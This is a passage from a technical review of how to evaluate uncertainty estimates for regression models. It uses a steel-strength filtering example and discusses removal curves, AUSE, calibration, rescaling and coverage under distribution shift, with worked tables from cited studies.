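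Rasmussen and colleagues apply the same idea to Spearman correlation. They draw an artificial error for each prediction from a normal distribution with the prediction's stated standard deviation, then compute the rank correlation between the stated standard deviations and the artificial errors. The average over about 1,000 repetitions is the correlation to expect if the stated standard deviations are correct. It was 0.31 for standard deviations spread evenly over a threefold range, from 0.5 to 1.5. In their chemical data, the highest standard deviations were also roughly three times the lowest, so even correct standard deviations would have a correlation far below 1.

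If the scores are correct and the errors are normally distributed, adding up the chances for every pair of the ten steels gives an expected correlation of 0.53. The observed correlation is slightly higher, at 0.58, so it gives no reason to doubt the order of the scores.

Comparing observed correlations with simulated ones revealed a fault in the nine random forests that Rasmussen and colleagues trained to predict logP. The observed correlations between score and error were 0.10 to 0.14, while simulations that assumed correct scores gave 0.18 to 0.21. The simulated values varied by only about 0.01 between repetitions, so chance can't explain the difference.

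The gap doesn't prove that the forests ranked the predictions wrongly, though. Their low scores were too low and their high scores too high, which raises the expected correlation without changing the observed one. Rasmussen and colleagues saw the opposite fault in a neural network for the same task, whose score was based on distance from the training examples. Its observed correlation was 0.23, but the expected one was only 0.13 because its uncertainties varied too little. Refitting the conversion from distance to uncertainty raised the expected correlation to 0.24 and left the observed one at 0.23.

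The forests' uncertainty scores were useful even though they correlated only weakly with error. For the forest trained on the most molecules, the correlation was 0.14, yet the error in the most uncertain group of 250 test molecules was nearly twice that in the least uncertain group. Someone looking only at the correlation might have dismissed this score as useless for finding high-error predictions.

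The main weakness of the simulated correlation is that it assumes a shape for the error distribution. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, repeated the simulation on nine published chemistry and materials data sets with normal errors and with a heavier-tailed distribution. The choice of distribution noticeably changed the gap between the observed and expected correlations. Normal distributions also fitted the scaled errors poorly in seven or eight of the nine sets. Pernot concludes that if the shape is unknown, one can only check that the correlation is positive, and that comparing its value between data sets makes little sense. Comparing two scores for the same predictions is safer because both rank the same errors.

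### A reference curve in place of the oracle

Pernot (2022) prefers to compare removal curves, and argues in *Confidence curves for UQ validation* that the oracle curve, the usual reference, is the wrong standard for a score meant to be a standard deviation. A score could match the oracle only if larger scores always came with larger errors, which almost never happens when errors are drawn at random from their stated distributions. The oracle also depends only on the errors, so comparing a score with it cannot show whether the values are all too large or all too small.

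Pernot's replacement is a probabilistic reference curve:

1. For each prediction, draw an artificial error from a distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to the stated uncertainty.
2. Compute the removal curve for the artificial errors, removing the highest stated uncertainties first.
3. Repeat this many times (Pernot used 500) and average the curves to get the reference.
4. At each point, take the range that contains 95% of the simulated curves as a confidence band.
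5. Compare the removal curve for the actual errors with the reference and its band.

The curves should use root-mean-square error, because the reference curve then hardly depends on the shape of the error distribution. Whatever that shape, the expected squared error of the remaining predictions is their average stated variance. A curve based on mean absolute error does depend on the shape unless every curve is divided by its starting value, which hides scaling faults in the stated uncertainties.

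For the ten steels, the reference is close to the root of the average stated variance. All values are in MPa:

| Steels removed | Actual error left | Expected if the scores are correct | Oracle |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 32.7 | 27.4 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 22.3 | 15.9 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 26.8 | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 6.2 |

The actual error stays well above the reference until steel 4 is removed. Steel 4's error is 3.7 times its score. If errors are normal and the scores are correct, the chance of a ratio that large among ten steels is about 0.2%, so the score would almost certainly be wrong. If errors instead follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, the chance is about 6%, and bad luck is a reasonable explanation. Pernot found that the confidence band also depends on the error distribution and widens when the tails are heavier. Ten steels are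 too few to establish which distribution is right. The rank correlation did not reveal the problem because it does not account for the size of errors.

Pernot tested the method on a random forest's 2,040 predictions of impurity diffusion in materials. The stated uncertainties were about 1.4 times too large on average, and the removal curve lay below the reference. The gaps between the two curves at 100 removal steps added up to 9.5, whereas with correct uncertainties the total would stay below 1.1 in 95% of simulations. Dividing every uncertainty by √2 reduced the total to 0.77, within its new limit of 0.83. Rescaling doesn't change the order in which predictions are removed, so failing Pernot's test doesn't mean that a filter will work badly.

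As with the ENCE, a score can pass and still be useless for filtering if it gives every steel the same, correct standard deviation. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* reports a milder form of this problem in forecasts of temperature and river flow. Statistical correction could make the link between spread and error as reliable as in a perfect ensemble, but it removed some of the information that the varying spread might have carried.

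### What the oracle still shows

The oracle is unattainable, but *ImmuVis* notes that it is a true lower bound, so it can help an engineer decide whether to work on the score. If the engineer needs a root-mean-square error of 10 MPa from the seven accepted steels, no score can achieve it, because even the oracle leaves 11.3 MPa. The engineer has to improve the model or accept fewer predictions. If the target is 15 MPa, the oracle shows that seven predictions were good enough, but not whether anyone could have identified them in advance.

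The oracle also works for scores that are not standard deviations, such as distance from the training data, whereas Pernot's reference needs a stated uncertainty from which to draw errors. Pernot accepts the oracle for scores meant to predict the size of each error. Two scores that rank the same predictions share an oracle curve, so the difference between their AUSE values depends only on their removal curves.

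Part of the gap between a score and the oracle comes from randomness in the errors, which no score can predict. Suppose every prediction has the same normal error distribution. No score could then rank the errors better than chance, but the oracle, which ranks predictions by their actual errors, would remove 44% of the squared error by discarding 10% of the predictions. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues measured this effect on artificial data by scoring the true distribution that had generated the data. Its AUSE, which measures the gap to the oracle, was 0.59 of the average error when the noise was constant and 0.23 when it varied with the input.

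On the data with varying noise, their ensemble also had an AUSE of 0.23. Although this is above zero, it left almost no room for improvement because the true distribution scored about the same. On the data with constant noise, one model's AUSE of 0.57 was slightly better than the true distribution's, which can only be luck.

For classifiers, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses a more attainable standard, which accepts the cases with the highest true probability of a correct answer rather than those that happened to be correct. It then counts how many cases would have to swap between accepted and rejected to match that standard. The equivalent for regression is to rank cases by their true expected error, which we can know in simulations but not in practice.

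A low AUSE can also be misleading. In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) used ten neural networks to predict daily river flow in 269 catchments in western Canada. The spread of the ten predictions had an AUSE of 0.071, which they describe as near-oracle. But ranking the predictions by predicted flow alone worked almost as well, because large flows tend to have large errors.

Hopson and colleagues had found the same problem with the Brahmaputra forecasts. Their simple statistical model estimated the expected error only from the amount of rain forecast, yet it outperformed the ensemble's spread on their correlation measure. Comparing a score with the probabilistic reference and the oracle would not reveal this problem, because neither comparison includes a simpler predictor of error. An engineer can check for it by ranking the steels by predicted strength and plotting the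 resulting removal curve beside the score's curve.

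## Why good coverage and good filtering can come apart

Prediction intervals can contain the right share of true values even when their widths are unrelated to the errors. An uncertainty score can also pick out the large errors when the intervals built from it are far too narrow. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for half of a model's predictions and 3 for the other half. The overall root-mean-square error is √((1 + 9)/2), or about 2.24.

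Score A gives standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5, half the correct values, so its 95% intervals contain the true value only 67% of the time. But a filter that flags the half with the higher scores still removes exactly the hard predictions, and the root-mean-square error falls from 2.24 to 1.

Score B gives every prediction the same interval, ±4.94. That interval contains nearly all the true values in the easy half and 90% in the hard half, so overall coverage is 95%. But score B cannot filter predictions, because it assigns them all the same uncertainty. The table also includes a doubled version of score A, and a score C that gives the easy predictions intervals three times as wide as those it gives the hard ones.

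| Score | 95% interval, easy half | 95% interval, hard half | Interval coverage | Root-mean-square error after flagging half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | ±0.98 | ±2.94 | 67% | 1.00 |
| A, doubled | ±1.96 | ±5.88 | 95% | 1.00 |
| B | ±4.94 | ±4.94 | 95% | 2.24 |
| C | ±14.8 | ±4.94 | 95% | 3.00 |

Three of the four scores have perfect coverage, but as filters they range from ideal to worse than no filter at all. A filter works when the wide intervals belong to the high-error predictions, and coverage doesn't measure this because it depends only on how many true values fall outside their intervals.

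At 95% coverage, the doubled score A has an average interval of ±3.92, narrower than score B's ±4.94, because its intervals are wide mainly where the errors are large.

### What rescaling can repair

Multiplying every score by a constant multiplies every interval width by the same constant. As the constant grows, the share of true values inside the intervals rises from almost none to almost all, so some constant gives 95% coverage, or as close to it as the number of cases allows. This works for any positive scores, including random ones and ones in the wrong order, such as score C. If a method reaches its target coverage only after someone fits such a constant, the coverage is no evidence that the scores can separate good predictions from bad.

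Because the factor leaves the order alone, recalibration by one factor can repair the scale of the scores but never their order.

The more flexible corrections described earlier, a rising line or a rising step function, also preserve the order of the scores, except that a step function can create ties. Using a separate correction factor for each group can change the order. Suppose a steel from one mill has a score of 20 and a steel from another has 25. If the first mill's scores need a factor of 1.5 and the second mill's need no correction, the corrected scores are 30 and 25, and the filter flags the first steel before the second. The order within each mill stays the same.

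### A random score that passes the coverage test

Levi and colleagues constructed an example in which the stated uncertainty is pure noise and the coverage is exactly right at every level:

1. The measured value y comes from a standard normal distribution, and the model always predicts 0.
2. For each case, the model draws another standard normal number z, unrelated to y. It states a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails, centred on 0 with scale |z|.
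3. The ratio of two independent standard normal numbers follows a Cauchy distribution with scale 1, so y/|z| does as well.
4. The measured value therefore falls below the stated 10th percentile 10% of the time, below the 90th percentile 90% of the time, and so on for every percentile.

The 50% interval shows why this works. For a Cauchy distribution centered at zero, it runs from minus the scale to plus the scale, so here it runs from −|z| to |z|. It contains y when |y| is smaller than |z|, which happens exactly half the time because the two numbers have the same distribution. But |z| carries no information about the size of the error, so a filter that flags the widest intervals flags cases at random. Levi and colleagues add that the example doesn't depend on the Cauchy distribution, although the version with normal distributions needs a less familiar construction.

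They also ran an experiment with 50,000 generated cases, in which x lay between 0.1 and 1 and y was normally distributed with mean x and standard deviation x, so the correct uncertainty was x. They trained a network to predict y, but assigned each prediction a random standard deviation between 1 and 10. They then used 6,000 separate cases to recalibrate these uncertainties with a method that Kuleshov and colleagues proposed in 2018. The method relabels percentiles, so if 70% of the measured values fall below the model's predicted 90th percentile, that becomes the 70th.

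After relabelling, the calibration curve lay almost on the diagonal, but the predicted standard deviations were still unrelated to the correct ones. The same relabelling applies to every case, so it cannot give hard cases wider intervals than easy ones.

For a model that predicts the mean correctly, the root-mean-square error on these data is 0.61. Flagging the half of cases with the highest true standard deviations would lower the error on the remaining cases to 0.35, while flagging half at random leaves it at 0.61. The calibration curve cannot show this difference. When Levi and colleagues trained the network to predict its uncertainty properly, it learned the correct values almost perfectly, but its curve after recalibration looked almost the same as the one for random values. They repeated the random test on the KITTI road scenes with an untrained uncertainty output, and the curve was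 again nearly perfect.

Error-based calibration does detect random scores. Cases with a stated standard deviation of 2 have the same typical error as cases with 9, so the plot of actual against stated error is flat instead of diagonal. Error-based calibration does not detect the problem with score B, so Levi and colleagues also measure how much the scores vary.

### Weather forecasts with equal coverage

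In *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels*, Miñoza, Laylo and Ibañez (2026) added uncertainty estimates to four AI weather models that normally give a single forecast: Nvidia's FourCastNetV2, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Microsoft's Aurora, and AIFS from the European weather centre ECMWF. The test covered 100 starting dates in 2021, each three days before a flood, storm, drought or temperature extreme somewhere in the world.

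The method uses the features that a model computes just before its output as inputs to a Gaussian process. A forecast gets a high uncertainty if its features are unlike those of the calibration forecasts. To make the calculation manageable, the team reduced the features to a few components in two ways. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which the features vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent signals, which the team expected to isolate rare extremes. The team then multiplied the uncertainties for each variable and lead time by a factor chosen to give 90% coverage.

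The scaling worked as intended, with coverage for temperature two metres above the ground between 89% and 91% for all four models at every lead time from 6 to 120 hours. Results were less uniform in a separate comparison of the two decompositions. The table lists this coverage alongside the coefficient of variation of the uncertainties for temperature at six hours.

| Model | Coverage, ICA | Coverage, SVD | Variation, ICA | Variation, SVD |
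|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIFS | 90.6% | 90.9% | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| FourCastNetV2 | 89.5% | 89.5% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Aurora | 90.1% | 58.1% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Pangu-Weather | 68.4% | 91.1% | 1.81 | 0.49 |

AIFS and FourCastNetV2 allow the clearest comparison of ICA and SVD, because both decompositions reached the target coverage. Their coverage was nearly identical, but the ICA intervals varied about five times as much. For sea-level pressure, Miñoza and colleagues report ICA uncertainties above 1,000 Pa for Typhoon Rai and below 500 Pa for routine weather outside the tropics. The SVD intervals were more uniform. If the uncertainties were correct, then in the log-normal model from the previous section, flagging the most uncertain tenth of forecasts would reduce the root-mean-square error by about 7% with a variation of 0.27 and by 1% with a variation of 0.05.

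This condition is the study's weak point, because intervals can vary for reasons unrelated to the errors, as Levi's random scores do, and there is little direct evidence that the study's intervals tracked the errors. The study gives Spearman correlations between uncertainty and error for temperature at the 850 hPa level, roughly 1.5 km up. In the text, the correlations for AIFS range from 0.25 to 0.33 across lead times, but in the table they range from 0.08 to 0.33, and three of the six are below 0.2. Across all four models, 14 of the 24 correlations are below 0.2, and chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.2 with 100 independent dates. The team also used this same correlation to choose the number of components, which tends to inflate it. The study doesn't compare the correlations for ICA and SVD.

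The interval widths raise another doubt about ICA. Variation that follows the errors should make intervals narrower on average at the same coverage, as it did for score A. But for AIFS temperature forecasts at 24 hours, the average uncertainty was 2.12 K with ICA, at 90% coverage, and 1.98 K with SVD, at 91%. ICA's intervals were more varied but also wider, so much of their variation probably did not follow the errors. However, ICA had slightly better CRPS values, by 3% for AIFS and 5% for FourCastNetV2, and that score rewards well-placed uncertainty. The study is good evidence that intervals with equal coverage can be very different, but weaker evidence that ICA would make the better filter.

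Miñoza and colleagues also report an extreme case of rescaling. With 100 components, the Gaussian process's correction for similarity to known cases removed 92% of FourCastNetV2's starting variance, and the calibration step had to multiply the remaining uncertainties by 10,000 to reach its target. They conclude that no uniform factor could restore the lost ability to tell forecasts apart. That principle is right, but small uncertainties don't harm a filter as long as their order is preserved, and the study gives no rank correlation for that setting.

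### Order and calibration on four artificial data sets

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues compared measures of uncertainty on artificial data, where the correct distribution is known. Each of their four data sets follows a cosine curve with a different complication:

- constant noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1;
- noise that varies along the curve, with a standard deviation of 0.4 × |cos(1.5πx)|;
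- two possible outcomes for each input, equally likely and at equal distances from a midpoint;
- a gap in the training data, which the test data fill.

They trained an ensemble of five networks and an energy-based model on each set. The ensemble predicts a normal distribution. The energy-based model rates how plausible each possible value is, so it can represent two separate peaks. The table gives AUSE as a fraction of the average error, and calibration error as the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and observed percentiles. Lower is better for both measures.

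| Data | AUSE, ensemble | AUSE, energy-based | Calibration error, ensemble | Calibration error, energy-based |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant noise | 0.592 | 0.571 | 0.0023 | 0.0032 |
| Varying noise | 0.233 | 0.242 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Two outcomes | 0.007 | 0.582 | 0.0229 | 0.0018 |
| Gap in training data | 0.602 | 1.389 | 0.0145 | 0.0298 |

On the two-outcome data, the ensemble combines the near-perfect AUSE mentioned earlier with a calibration error 13 times that of the other model. It predicts one wide normal distribution around the midpoint, where the measured values almost never fall. Since each error is close to the predicted standard deviation, intervals meant to contain half the values would contain almost none, and intervals meant to contain 95% would contain nearly all. The ensemble's uncertainty still ranks its predictions by error very well, because the midpoint is furthest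 from the measured values where the predicted distribution is widest. The ensemble is therefore unsuitable for estimating which values are possible, even though its uncertainty is nearly ideal for filtering out its worst predictions.

The models in the first two rows have the opposite problem. Both are well calibrated on both data sets, but with constant noise their uncertainty can't identify the high-error predictions, so their AUSE is about what a random order would give.

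The last row is a point in AUSE's favour. A random order's removal curve stays flat at 1, so its expected AUSE cannot be above 1 on this scale. The energy-based model's AUSE was 1.389, so its order was worse than random, and a filter built on it would have raised the error of the accepted predictions. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues thought the two models' predicted distributions looked alike in the gap, and took the large difference in AUSE as a sign that the measure may be unstable. But the calibration error also doubled between the two models, so it was no more stable than AUSE here.

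### The advice against Spearman correlation

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues recommend calibration error as the most stable and interpretable measure, and advise replacing Spearman correlation with AUSE. They found that Spearman correlation was erratic on small test sets and shrank towards zero as the sets grew. They attribute this to how much errors can differ between cases with similar stated uncertainty.

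That explains why the correlation is below 1, but not why it would be close to 0. On the varying-noise data, the paper reports a correlation of 0.028 for the true distribution, the one that generated the data, but the definition of the data implies a much higher value. If the inputs are spread evenly, the average standard deviation is 2/π of its maximum and the average variance is half of its maximum. With these values, the formula for a perfect score gives a Pearson correlation of 0.50, and a numerical calculation gives a rank correlation of about 0.5. With 1,000 test cases, chance would change these by only a few hundredths.

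The paper's AUSE values also contradict the near-zero correlation. The true distribution's AUSE was 0.59 with constant noise but 0.23 with varying noise, where a score unrelated to the errors would have had about two-thirds. The conflict is larger on the two-outcome data, where the ensemble has an AUSE of 0.007 and a reported Spearman correlation of −0.042. An AUSE that close to zero means the uncertainties and the errors are in nearly the same order, so the correlation should be close to 1.

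The calculation probably contains a mistake. Correlating the uncertainties with signed errors, or with errors in a shuffled order, would produce this pattern, in which the correlations are sizeable by chance in small samples and shrink to zero in large ones. The experiments are therefore not evidence against Spearman correlation. The better argument for AUSE, given earlier, is that it accounts for how large the errors are.

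Xiang, Barnes and colleagues (2023) give the opposite advice in *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation*. They estimate distances from single photographs and prefer Spearman correlation because the raw AUSE can fall when only the accuracy improves. Dividing by the average error, as Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues do, removes this effect when all errors shrink by the same proportion. Spearman correlation and AUSE are more alike than the conflicting advice suggests, since both use only the order of the uncertainty scores. Neither would have shown that score A's intervals were half the correct width.

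### Which property a filter needs

If a laboratory flags a fixed share of its steels, it only needs a score that ranks them well by prediction error, so interval coverage doesn't matter when choosing the score. Score A would work perfectly despite its 67% coverage, while score B would be useless despite its 95% coverage.

When a filter uses a tolerance in real units, the scale of the uncertainties matters. In the two-halves example, suppose the filter accepts a prediction if its 95% interval is no wider than ±3. Score A's intervals are all narrower than that, so the filter accepts every prediction, and 16% of them are off by more than 3. With score A doubled, the filter accepts only the easy half, where 0.3% of predictions are off by more than 3. With score B, it accepts nothing. This filter needs error-based calibration, which means that the stated uncertainties match the errors at each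 level of uncertainty. Correct coverage over all cases is not enough, because with Levi's random scores, large errors would be as common among the accepted predictions as among the rest.

When each rejection carries a fixed penalty, the filter needs uncertainty scores with both the right order and the right scale. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) studies a filter whose loss is the squared error for each accepted prediction and λ for each rejected one, so the earlier penalty rule applies: accept when the stated variance is at most λ. With λ = 2.5, score A's variances of 0.25 and 2.25 both pass, and the average loss is 5. Score B rejects everything, for an average loss of 2.5. The doubled score A accepts only the easy half, for an average loss of 1.75. The uncorrected score A has the highest loss of the three, even though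 its order is perfect.

Schneider and colleagues prove that calibration error and the area under a removal curve can each rank models differently from this cost, even when the cost is averaged over a range of λ. Both measures depend on how cases compare with one another, while the cost is computed for each case separately. The proof does not show how often these measures pick the wrong model.

The usual training loss for predicted variances does correspond to this decision. For an error e and a stated variance σ², weight each possible λ by 1/λ² and add up the costs from some small value ε upwards:

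∫ from σ² to ∞ of e²/λ² dλ + ∫ from ε to σ² of λ/λ² dλ = e²/σ² + log σ² − log ε

Apart from the constant log ε, this is the loss. It therefore tests both order and scale, but it gives more weight to very small rejection costs, which few users face. Schneider and colleagues propose averaging over realistic costs instead. For example, an engineer who would skip another fatigue test only if the expected squared error were below some figure between 400 and 2,500 MPa² can average over that range.

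A score's order is harder to get right than its scale. With enough measured steels, an engineer can correct the scale afterwards, or set the threshold on the raw scores by counting large errors, but neither step improves a poor order. When two scores are available for the same model, the better choice is usually the one that ranks the errors better near the intended threshold, even if its intervals start with the wrong coverage. The scale correction holds only while new steels resemble the measured ones. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, ensembles ranked their errors better on atomic arrangements with higher energies than those they were trained on, but their calibration error rose several-fold.

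## Whether the filter holds when the data change

An engineer needs a filter most for unfamiliar steels, because past measurements show how large the errors on familiar ones tend to be. But all the checks and corrections described so far rely on errors from steels already measured. Whether these methods also work for new steels depends on how the new steels differ from the measured ones.

### What a score can and can't detect

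Suppose the model was trained on one mill's steels and the laboratory starts buying from another. The new mill may sell more high-carbon steel, but only of kinds already in the training data. Statisticians call this covariate shift, because only the mix of inputs has changed. Or the new steels may contain more chromium than any in the training data, so that the model has to extrapolate. Or they may have the same recorded features as the old steels but different strengths, because they come from hotter furnaces and the data don't include furnace temperature. The relation between input and target has then changed, which is called conditional shift.

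An uncertainty score depends only on the inputs, so it can respond to a new mix of inputs or to inputs outside the training range, though not every score does. It can't respond to a change in the relationship between features and strength, because two steels with the same features get the same score whichever mill made them. If only that relationship changes, the filter flags the same share of steels as before, and only new strength measurements can show that the errors have grown.

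### A benchmark with increasing shift

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods on seven public data sets with no shift, a mild shift and a hard shift. For the hard shift, they split each data set along a variable that matters in practice:

| Data | Predicted quantity | Training cases | Hard-shift test cases |
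|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days old |
| Buildings | Heating load | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Yachts | Hull resistance | Lower speeds | Higher speeds |
| Naval turbines | Compressor wear | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Jet engines | Remaining life | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults |
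| Air sensor | Carbon monoxide | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 |

The first five data sets require extrapolation. In the last two, the inputs largely overlap but their relation to the target changes.

For the mild shift, the team usually assigned cases to training or testing at random, with odds based on the same variable. A case one standard deviation below the average had an 82% chance of going into training, while a case one standard deviation above had an 18% chance. Both sets therefore covered the whole range, but the test cases were concentrated at the high end. For the jet engines, the training data instead included a few engines from the set with the new fault.

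The team tuned every method using only the training side of each split, as an engineer would have to before deploying a model. They ran each method five times on each split and requested 95% intervals. The table gives the average interval coverage over the seven data sets, and the average width as a share of the range of target values.

| Method | Coverage, no shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
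|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble (five networks) | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| NGBoost (trees predicting a mean and spread) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Quantile random forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 26% |
| Boosted quantile trees | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 25% |
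| Quantile neural network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 27% |
| Split conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal quantile trees | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformal quantile trees | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 36% |

The weighted method can abstain, so its figures include only the cases where it did not. Under hard shift, it abstained on every case in three data sets.

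With no shift, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test cases on every data set, as their guarantee implies. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always answer. Coverage for those methods depended on the kind of shift, averaging 46% on the five extrapolation data sets and 81% on the other two.

No method was clearly best under hard shift. Ranking the 11 methods by a score that penalizes both wide intervals and misses showed no systematic difference between them (p = 0.63), but seven data sets are too few to rule out a difference.

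Coverage tended to fall more where prediction errors grew more, with a Spearman correlation of 0.74 across methods and data sets. The typical root-mean-square error grew 1.4-fold on the power plant data set and 70-fold on the yacht data set. Most intervals didn't widen enough to match the larger errors.

### How each kind of model extrapolates

For a filter, coverage matters less than how interval widths change on unfamiliar inputs, which depends on the kind of model.

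A decision tree splits the range of each input at certain values and gives every case beyond the last split the same prediction and interval. In the heating data, buildings with 40% glazing needed 25.4 kWh/m² on average, but the quantile forest predicted 22.8, the value it had learned at 25% glazing. Coverage was between 2% and 4% for all the tree-based methods that always answer. A conformal correction made almost no difference, because it widens the interval by an amount learned where the predictions were good. A filter on these widths gives a building with 40% glazing the same score as an otherwise identical one with 25%, so it cannot flag the extra glazing.

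The variance of a Gaussian process returns to its prior value far from the training data, so its intervals widen. This explains the high coverage under hard shift, but it can make the intervals useless for estimating the target. On the naval data, one version covered every test case with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of target values. Such wide intervals are much less of a problem for a filter, because a threshold in the units of the target would flag all these predictions, which is sensible for inputs far from the training data.

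How fast the intervals widen depends on the kernel, the function that measures similarity between inputs. Choosing the kernel on the training data was unreliable for extrapolation. The chosen kernels cut the conformal Gaussian process's coverage on the naval data from 100% to 54%, but raised it on the heating data from 25% to 72%. Across all the tuned methods, improvement on held-out training data correlated with improvement on test data at 0.33 with no shift, 0.40 under mild shift and 0.04 under hard shift. An engineer who expects to extrapolate can't rely on validation to pick the best settings.

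The deep ensemble is the most encouraging case for the ranking view. Under hard shift, the median Spearman correlation between the width of its intervals and the size of its errors was 0.65, although the intervals covered only 60% of cases. The networks tended to disagree more where their errors were larger, but the intervals were still too narrow. If the errors were normally distributed and all the stated standard deviations were too small by the same factor, 60% coverage would imply a factor of about 2.3.

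However, the correlation was uneven across the seven data sets. Its mean was only 0.52, which implies the three weakest averaged no more than about 0.35. Lawal and colleagues also point out that networks reveal an unfamiliar input only if they happen to extrapolate differently on it.

The median correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23 for the tree-based quantile methods, and constant-width conformal intervals cannot rank predictions by uncertainty, with or without shift. Rescaling might fix the ensemble's intervals if measurements from the new conditions were available, but it would not fix these other intervals.

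### Weighted conformal prediction

When new inputs overlap the old, conformal prediction can correct for the new mix by giving more influence to measured cases that resemble the new ones. Each steel gets a weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how common its features are among the new steels relative to the old ones. To compute an interval for a new steel:

1. Compute the ratio of error to score for each calibration steel, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.
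2. Add up the weights of the calibration steels and the new steel.
3. Starting from the smallest ratio, accumulate the calibration weights until they reach a share 1 − α of that total. The ratio at that point is q̂.
4. If all the calibration weights together fall short of that share, the interval is infinitely wide, so the method abstains.

In the earlier example of ten steels with a target of 80%, q̂ was 1.45 without weights. If the new mill's products resemble steels 8, 9 and 10, those three might get a weight of 3 each and the others 1. The calibration weights then sum to 16. A new steel with a weight of 3 brings the total to 19, and 80% of that is 15.2. The nine smallest ratios have a combined weight of 15, so q̂ is the tenth ratio, 3.71. For a steel with a score of 20, the interval widens from ±29 to ±74 MPa.

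If the new steel's weight were 6, the total would be 22. The calibration weights would sum to 16, less than the required 17.6, so the method would abstain. In general, it abstains when the new case has more than a share α of the total weight, which means that too few measured cases resemble it.

The effective sample size expresses how many equally weighted cases would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

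ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

For these ten steels, it is 16²/34, or about 7.5. It approaches 1 if a single steel has nearly all the weight.

The true weights are usually unknown. Lawal and colleagues estimated them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. An input's estimated weight is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the input is new. This method requires the features of the new steels but not their measured strengths.

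Under mild shift, the method abstained on at most 1% of cases where the effective sample size was above 120. It abstained on 26% of the concrete cases (effective sample size 38), 54% of the buildings (12) and 76% of the yachts (7). These high rates came from having too few relevant measured cases, and better weights wouldn't have lowered them. On the six data sets where the team knew the exact weights, using them raised the average abstention rate slightly, from 26% to 28%.

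On the five extrapolation data sets, the method abstained on 98% of cases under hard shift, and on every case in three of them. This is the right response because the old data contain no errors from the new region, so no method that uses only those data can guarantee coverage there.

Passing the check on the inputs did not guarantee a good prediction. On the concrete data, it gave intervals for 3% of cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength, though this figure is rough because it rests on about eight cases per run. On the power plant data, it gave intervals for 5% of cases, about 100 per run, and 93% of the intervals contained the true value.

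### A sensor that went wrong in winter

The air-quality data come from a low-cost sensor beside a road in an Italian city, next to a certified instrument that measured the true carbon monoxide level. Models trained on data from before December 2004 predicted that level from the sensor's signals through the winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter hours had a value outside the range in the training data. But cold weather and the sensor's ageing changed how its signals related to the carbon monoxide level.

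The four methods that the team tracked month by month covered 93% to 97% of the true values on held-out hours from before December. From December to March, the Gaussian process covered only 69% to 74%, the deep ensemble 77% to 84%, and the conformal quantile trees 86% to 93%. Coverage dropped in the first month and stayed low, so a test in November would not have revealed the problem.

The two Gaussian-process methods did worst here, although they had the highest average coverage under hard shift. Their intervals widen when inputs are far from the training data, but most of these inputs weren't far from it.

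Weighted conformal prediction abstained on 68% of the winter hours and covered 95% of the rest. Its classifier evidently distinguished many winter hours from earlier ones, so part of the change was in the inputs. But the weights correct only for the changed mix of inputs, so the good coverage on the remaining hours was fortunate and not guaranteed.

Data can also change in a way that an ordinary random split hides. Each jet engine contributes many rows, and its rows resemble one another. When the team put some rows from each engine into training and others into calibration, the calibration errors were too small, because the model had already trained on those engines. Coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 percentage points lower than when the team kept each engine's rows together, and up to 12 points lower in the worst band of remaining life. Similarly, a laboratory with several specimens from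 each furnace batch should keep each batch together when it splits its data.

### Groups that a filter can harm

Under mild shift, average coverage was still 81% to 95%, but for ten of the 12 methods it was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the worst subgroup. In the concrete, yacht and naval turbine datasets, the subgroups were bands of the variable that had shifted, so the worst subgroup was usually the one furthest from the training data. Only the conformal Gaussian process and weighted conformal prediction, whose interval widths change in response to the shift, kept the gap to about 4 points.

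Filtering can increase differences in error between groups. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) predicted the annual medical costs of 1,000 people, 662 women and 338 men. As they rejected more of the cases with the highest predicted variance, the error fell for the women who remained but rose for the men.

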